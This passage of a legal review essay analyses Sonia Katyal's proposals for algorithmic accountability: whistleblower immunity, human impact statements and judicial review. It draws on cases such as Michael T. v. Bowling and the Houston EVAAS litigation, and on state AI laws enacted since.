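Katyal cites newspaper figures on how organizations first detect fraud to show that insiders are worth protecting. She reports that employee tips first revealed nearly 40% of cases, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management review. These figures match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, but the survey's 40% covers tips from all sources. Employees supplied only about half of the tips, and the rest came from customers, suppliers, anonymous sources and others.

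A bigger problem with the comparison to bias is that that survey covers occupational fraud, in which people steal from or cheat the organization they work for. The employer is the victim and wants to hear about it, whereas a biased hiring model harms outsiders and the employer may like its results. Bias is also harder to recognize than a forged invoice, because an engineer sees nothing wrong in any single rejection. She has to compare selection rates for men and women, and many engineers never see data on sex or race.

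In an experiment with about 2,000 employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards for reporting misconduct can be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people find the misconduct morally offensive. Rewards mattered more when the misconduct seemed minor. The DTSA offers no rewards, so it is likely to work best for blatant discrimination and worst for an unintended gap of a few percentage points.

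The article's own examples of bad software also do not show insiders exposing the problems. Italian officials noticed rigged traffic lights because of the number of tickets. Outside researchers began to expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars on the road, and litigation revealed the flaws in New Jersey's breathalyzer. Whistleblowers can still matter, especially for systems whose effects outsiders cannot measure, but the article gives little evidence of how often they would come forward about bias.

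### Her caveats

Katyal admits that employees will often struggle to tell whether a biased result is illegal. For example, the travel site Orbitz showed more expensive hotels to Mac users, which may be unfair but is not clearly unlawful. She hopes the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices could cover some of these unclear cases. The commission used it this way in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had produced more false alarms in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

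She also expects some companies to respond to the immunity by letting fewer employees see the algorithm. This is a serious objection to relying on whistleblowing alone, but less serious if companies also write impact statements, because the people who calculate the selection rates and compare the alternatives learn enough to report a problem. Voluntary statements do not solve this, since a company that fears disclosure can decline to write one.

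Her last worry about impact statements is that they can become "a mere procedural tool." Later scholarship has mostly taken up this point.

### Reception

Katyal repeated the argument in a chapter with almost the same title, *Private Accountability in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in a Cambridge University Press handbook on the law of algorithms. Selbst, whose earlier work she had adapted, cites her article both on trade secrecy and as a review of several kinds of impact assessment. He is less hopeful than she is that assessments will change what companies build, because firms want to make money and avoid liability, and this will shape how they complete the assessments. Hiring outside assessors may not help much, since they depend on the companies for business.

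He still thinks assessments are worthwhile as a source of information. Regulators could use even imperfect records from many firms to learn which design choices cause harm, and so prepare for stricter rules. But they can learn only from records they receive, so this benefit depends on a legal duty to report or publish them, which Katyal's proposal lacks.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further, warning that audits risk entrenching the industry's power and distracting from structural change, and that companies are already positioning themselves as leaders in auditing. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* argues that a company should answer to an outside forum, such as a regulator, that itself answers to the public. The human impact statement falls short of this because its overseer answers to the company.

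### What lawmakers did next

Legislators have since acted on both whistleblowing and assessments, but the newest laws on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophes.

| Measure | What it does | Does it cover discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Protects some safety staff at developers of the most advanced models | No, mainly catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in 2025 | Would ban retaliation against people who report AI dangers or violations | Yes, if it violates federal law |
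| Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No, catastrophic risk |
| Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect | Yes |
| Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024 | Called for impact assessments of systems used in important decisions | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since 2023 | Requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools | Yes, by sex and race |

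SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to deal with such risks. They would not protect the engineer in the example, although an older California law protects employees who report almost any suspected legal violation to the government or a supervisor.

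The federal bill is closer to what Katyal had in mind. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had cosponsored the DTSA's immunity provision, introduced it in May 2025. It would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, remedies the DTSA does not provide.

In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. These auditors are more independent than the overseer in a human impact statement, but they will look for different harms.

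Colorado's act came closest to Katyal's human impact statement. It also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which resembles the substantive commitment she proposed. In 2025 legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it, and in December 2025 President Trump singled it out in an executive order against state AI laws. Congress has considered a national requirement for impact assessments since 2019 but has not passed one.

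New York City's law shows how little a duty can achieve when companies decide for themselves whether it applies. It requires employers to publish selection rates much like those in the example, but not to act on any gap between them. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

The federal government has retreated from disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits algorithms. After the April 2025 executive order on disparate impact, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending charges that relied on the theory alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for organizations it funds. Federal enforcement had once achieved a good deal. In 2013 the auto lender Ally agreed to pay $80 million after regulators estimated borrowers' race from their surnames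 and addresses and concluded that Black borrowers were paying nearly $300 more than white borrowers.

Private suits continue, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 proceed as a group against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that class actions will be important wherever AI laws allow private enforcement, because the same tool can harm many people in similar ways. The DTSA still protects the engineer whether she goes to a lawyer or a federal agency, but a lawyer is now much more likely than an agency to act on a disparate impact complaint.

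## Judicial review of automated decisions

An impact statement or a whistleblower can expose a biased system, but someone with authority still has to stop it. In her 2022 Daedalus essay, Katyal gives that job to judges or court-like bodies, and justifies this with a theory about when judges may overrule elected legislatures.

### Footnote four

In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk," skimmed milk mixed with non-dairy fat, across state lines. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that courts should generally defer to legislatures on economic matters. In the fourth footnote, for which the case is remembered, he suggested that judges might look harder at some other laws, including those that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities." A small and disliked group cannot easily find the allies it needs to defeat such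 a law by voting.

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), Ely built a full theory on the possibility that Stone had only raised. He wanted to explain how unelected judges in a democracy could strike down laws without imposing their own values. His answer, representation reinforcement, was that judges should police the political process and mostly leave its results alone.

Ely thought the political process could fail in two ways. People in power may keep others from replacing them, for example by refusing to redraw districts that favor their own voters. Or everyone may have a vote, but the majority's representatives keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility or a prejudiced refusal to see shared interests. Ely's remedy for the second failure was "virtual representation," which ties the interests of people without power to those of people who have it. For instance, if a state must tax visitors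 at the same rate as residents, it cannot raise visitors' taxes without angering its own voters.

### From ballots to data

Katyal argues that certain AI systems "almost perfectly" replicate the dangers that worried Stone and Ely. In her analogy, a group missing from the training data resembles a minority with no voice in the legislature. Overexposure in the data can be as harmful as absence from it, as with the Black families in Allegheny County's child welfare records. The disadvantage also tends to last, because the model's decisions become new data.

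Three trends make the harm harder to contest. Privatization gives public decisions to contractors, who can claim their methods are trade secrets. Prediction lets governments act on what a person is likely to do, which is difficult to disprove. Automation makes decisions cheaper, but the people affected often don't get adequate notice or a real chance to object.

Katyal mainly proposes separating the reviewer from the system under review, much as the Constitution separates courts from legislatures. The reviewer would represent people who had no say in the design, and could advise against using a measure that reflects unequal opportunity. She bases this proposal on the data protection impact assessment in European law, so the essay repeats the UCLA article's mistake about the "controller," whom she now compares to a judge.

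She also wants due process built into AI systems, so that people learn the reasons for a decision and can challenge it. Where existing law makes a lawsuit too difficult, she would set up independent "quasi-judicial bodies" to review decisions. She does not say who would appoint them or whether companies would have to obey them. A body with power over private companies would need a statute, so this part of the plan depends on legislators, whom courts should distrust under Ely's theory.

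### A secret budget in West Virginia

Katyal's first case concerns a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities. Katyal writes that the woman's Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. According to a review in Jotwell, the woman also lost her community placement and faced a serious risk of being institutionalized.

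The 2016 opinion in *Michael T. v. Bowling*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, gives a different order of events. The program pays for care that lets people with intellectual and developmental disabilities live at home or in small group homes. Each year the vendor, APS Healthcare, assessed every member and ran the results through its algorithm to set a budget. According to the plaintiffs, APS had done this since about the fall of 2011, but it also routinely approved requests for more money. In September 2014, state officials discovered that the program was overspending and took over those approvals. They turned the calculated budget from a starting point into something close to a limit, and the number of members who received more than their calculated budgets fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015.

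The state could not explain the budget amount. Letters to members gave the amount without reasons, and the official in charge of the program testified that she did not know the individual variables or their weights. Appeals were little help because hearing officers treated the budget as a policy they had no power to change, and the state had won every appeal hearing that fiscal year.

One plaintiff, Tara R., lost her appeal and later moved from her family's home to a residence with intensive support. Her new budget was larger than what she had received before the cuts.

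Judge Thomas Johnston used the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. The plaintiffs could lose care they needed to stay out of an institution. The risk of error was serious because the algorithm had no "ascertainable standards," and the state offered little evidence that using clear standards would burden it. Johnston ordered the state to restore the 2014 budgets of the named plaintiffs whose funding had fallen.

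This was a preliminary injunction, so the plaintiffs had to show only that they were likely to win. Johnston said he was not ruling on the substance of the benefit decisions. Katyal presents the phrase "unacceptable risk" as the court's conclusion, but Johnston was quoting a dissent by Justice John Paul Stevens in another case.

Johnston soon certified a class of everyone subject to the algorithm. In 2017 he declined to extend the injunction to the class because the state had designed a replacement, according to *Michael T. v. Bowling*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. *Michael T. v. Crouch*, a 2018 opinion from the same West Virginia court, describes the replacement, which sets budgets using clearly identified variables, such as where a person lives and the answers to specific assessment questions, and lets members ask for exceptions. Johnston found that the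 new system fixed the due process problems and dismissed the claims as moot.

The plaintiffs won an understandable formula for a program of more than 4,600 people, but no guarantee of larger budgets. They brought due process and disability law claims but no equal protection claim, so the court never considered the part of Katyal's theory that concerns constitutional protection of minorities from discrimination.

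### Secret scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. In general terms, EVAAS compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If a teacher's students fall 3.2 points short of average growth and the standard error is 1.7, her index is about −1.9 and she rates "below" average. With a standard error of 1.5, her index would be about −2.1, which puts her in the bottom category, "well below."

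Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The local union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, as Education Week (2017) reported.

SAS kept its source code from both the district and the teachers, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district also would not promptly correct a known mistake. Changing one teacher's information meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

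In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith denied the request on the procedural due process claim and granted it on every other claim. His ruling was narrower than Katyal suggests when she writes that the court "ruled against adopting use of the software."

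The due process claim relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them retested, and an appeals court found this unfair. Smith agreed that the teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. An accurate score here meant only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data.

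The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching. The district only needed a rational basis for using EVAAS, and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores correlated with effectiveness, at least as measured by standardized tests. Smith quoted a Tennessee judge's example of a truly irrational measure, which was to rate teachers by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season.

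The teachers claimed that the district violated equal protection by sorting them by score and pressing supervisors to match classroom ratings to the scores. The claim did not involve race. Smith doubted that the district's practice was a classification at all, and held that it would pass the same lenient test if it were.

The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not verify. The union's side said in a statement published by the American Federation of Teachers that this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

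Katyal is therefore right that the teachers gained much by going to court, although she overstates what the judge decided. She also writes that EVAAS led to the dismissal of twelve teachers, but according to the opinion, all twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings. More important for her work on secrecy, she leaves off the end of the judge's sentence about the remedy. He said that the district should drop the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact." This remedy would stop a government from using a secret score for dismissals but would not make anyone disclose the code, which is quite different from controlled disclosure.

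### Where the analogy breaks down

Representation in data is not much like representation in politics. A legislator can argue and bargain for a group, and its members can vote her out, but a database record does nothing for the person it describes, and more records may bring more scrutiny. The plaintiffs in Katyal's own cases could not find out how the software used the data. Missing data was not their problem, since APS assessed every member of the West Virginia program each year and SAS had years of test results for Houston's students.

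Ely's theory fits better where AI affects politics directly. Overton (2025) warns in *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* of disinformation aimed at particular racial groups and of racial bias in automated election administration. Both can affect who votes and who wins, which was Ely's subject.

The intent requirement in equal protection claims is a bigger obstacle. In *Washington v. Davis* the Supreme Court upheld a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. Three years later it added that claimants must show officials acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Developers who overlook a group because it is missing from their data have no such purpose. Ely's theory offers little help because it also treats prejudice as an attitude. Laws against disparate impact can reach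 these developers, but legislatures have to enact them.

The Constitution also rarely applies to private companies. Both of Katyal's cases were against public bodies, but she says the lack of representation in AI is "in private industry."

Katyal also accepts the criticism that Ely cared too much about process and too little about substantive rights, citing the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe. In a 1980 article, Tribe argued that nobody can say the process has failed without first deciding which interests deserve protection. Every legislature passes laws against the interests of burglars, for example, but few people think courts should protect those interests.

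The same problem arises with data, because a reviewer has to decide which groups a model must represent and which errors matter most. The dispute over COMPAS showed that reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Katyal avoids part of the objection by openly asking for "a deeper, more substantive equality." But Ely's theory appealed largely because it was meant to keep judges out of such choices. Once she gives up that restraint, she needs a separate argument for letting judges make them.

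### Rights or policy

In the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Aziz Huq, on whose work Katyal draws, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argue that asking what policy an AI system carries out is usually more useful than asking whether it violates someone's rights. A right is one person's claim against another, but changing a model affects everyone it scores. Reducing one kind of error changes how often the opposite error occurs and who suffers from it. In Houston, for example, correcting one teacher's score could alter all the others.

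Huq and Cuéllar use the example of MiDAS, a system Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud. Over two years, the state used it to accuse more than 40,000 people, with penalties of 400%. Gilman, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, cites an audit that found 93% of the accusations wrong. A due process challenge succeeded, but Huq and Cuéllar think it missed many people's main worry, that the governor was using the system to shrink the welfare state. They note that the agency had only 12 employees to resolve fraud allegations before the pandemic. A court can order better notice and hearings without questioning the policy behind the system.

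The West Virginia case partly supports them, because the state kept its control over spending. But the state redesigned its system only after the plaintiffs won an injunction. Lawsuits can also compensate people for past harm, which better policy does not do. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused could seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million.

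Lawyers still find these claims useful. Howe argues in *New Technologies, Old Rights* that litigation remains a powerful tool where nobody directly regulates the technology used by benefits agencies. In August 2024, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the state had violated Medicaid enrollees' due process rights in a case about an eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte.

Bloch-Wehba, from whom Katyal took both of her cases, is less enthusiastic about lawsuits. Her *Access to Algorithms* emphasizes public records laws, which anyone can use without having suffered harm. *When Algorithms Control Justice, Who Can Check The Math?* (Fordham Law News, 2019) reports her view that legislation is the better way to secure transparency because lawsuits have uneven results.

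Review before launch can prevent harm that a court would otherwise have to repair. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* describes how advocates audited an algorithm for home care benefits before a state adopted it and projected that it would cut off more than half of recipients. After they presented this projection to the agency, the final version cut off far fewer people, though some long-time recipients still lost benefits. Katyal's separate reviewer could do this kind of audit, which does not require a constitutional violation.

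In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, the essay printed just before Katyal's, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the legal scholar Martha Minow (2022) point out that a prediction about a person's future has no established fact to check it against. Any reviewer could therefore confirm that the software followed its method, as the Houston teachers wanted to do, without learning whether the prediction is right. Dwork and Minow want the means of correcting errors to grow with the risk, and say that designers who find this too expensive are "scaling irresponsibly."

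### Reception

The essay seems to have attracted little discussion. Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law*, cites it in a footnote as a discussion of "the use of AI in judicial review," but Katyal's subject is judicial review of the use of AI.

Katyal hopes that judicial review can help make AI fairer and more accountable, but some recent scholarship is much gloomier. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a paper in which the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with institutions such as the rule of law. The Houston and West Virginia cases are some evidence against so broad a claim, at least for systems that score people, because judges in both places dealt with secret algorithms by applying rules that courts had developed for disability benefits and drug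 tests.
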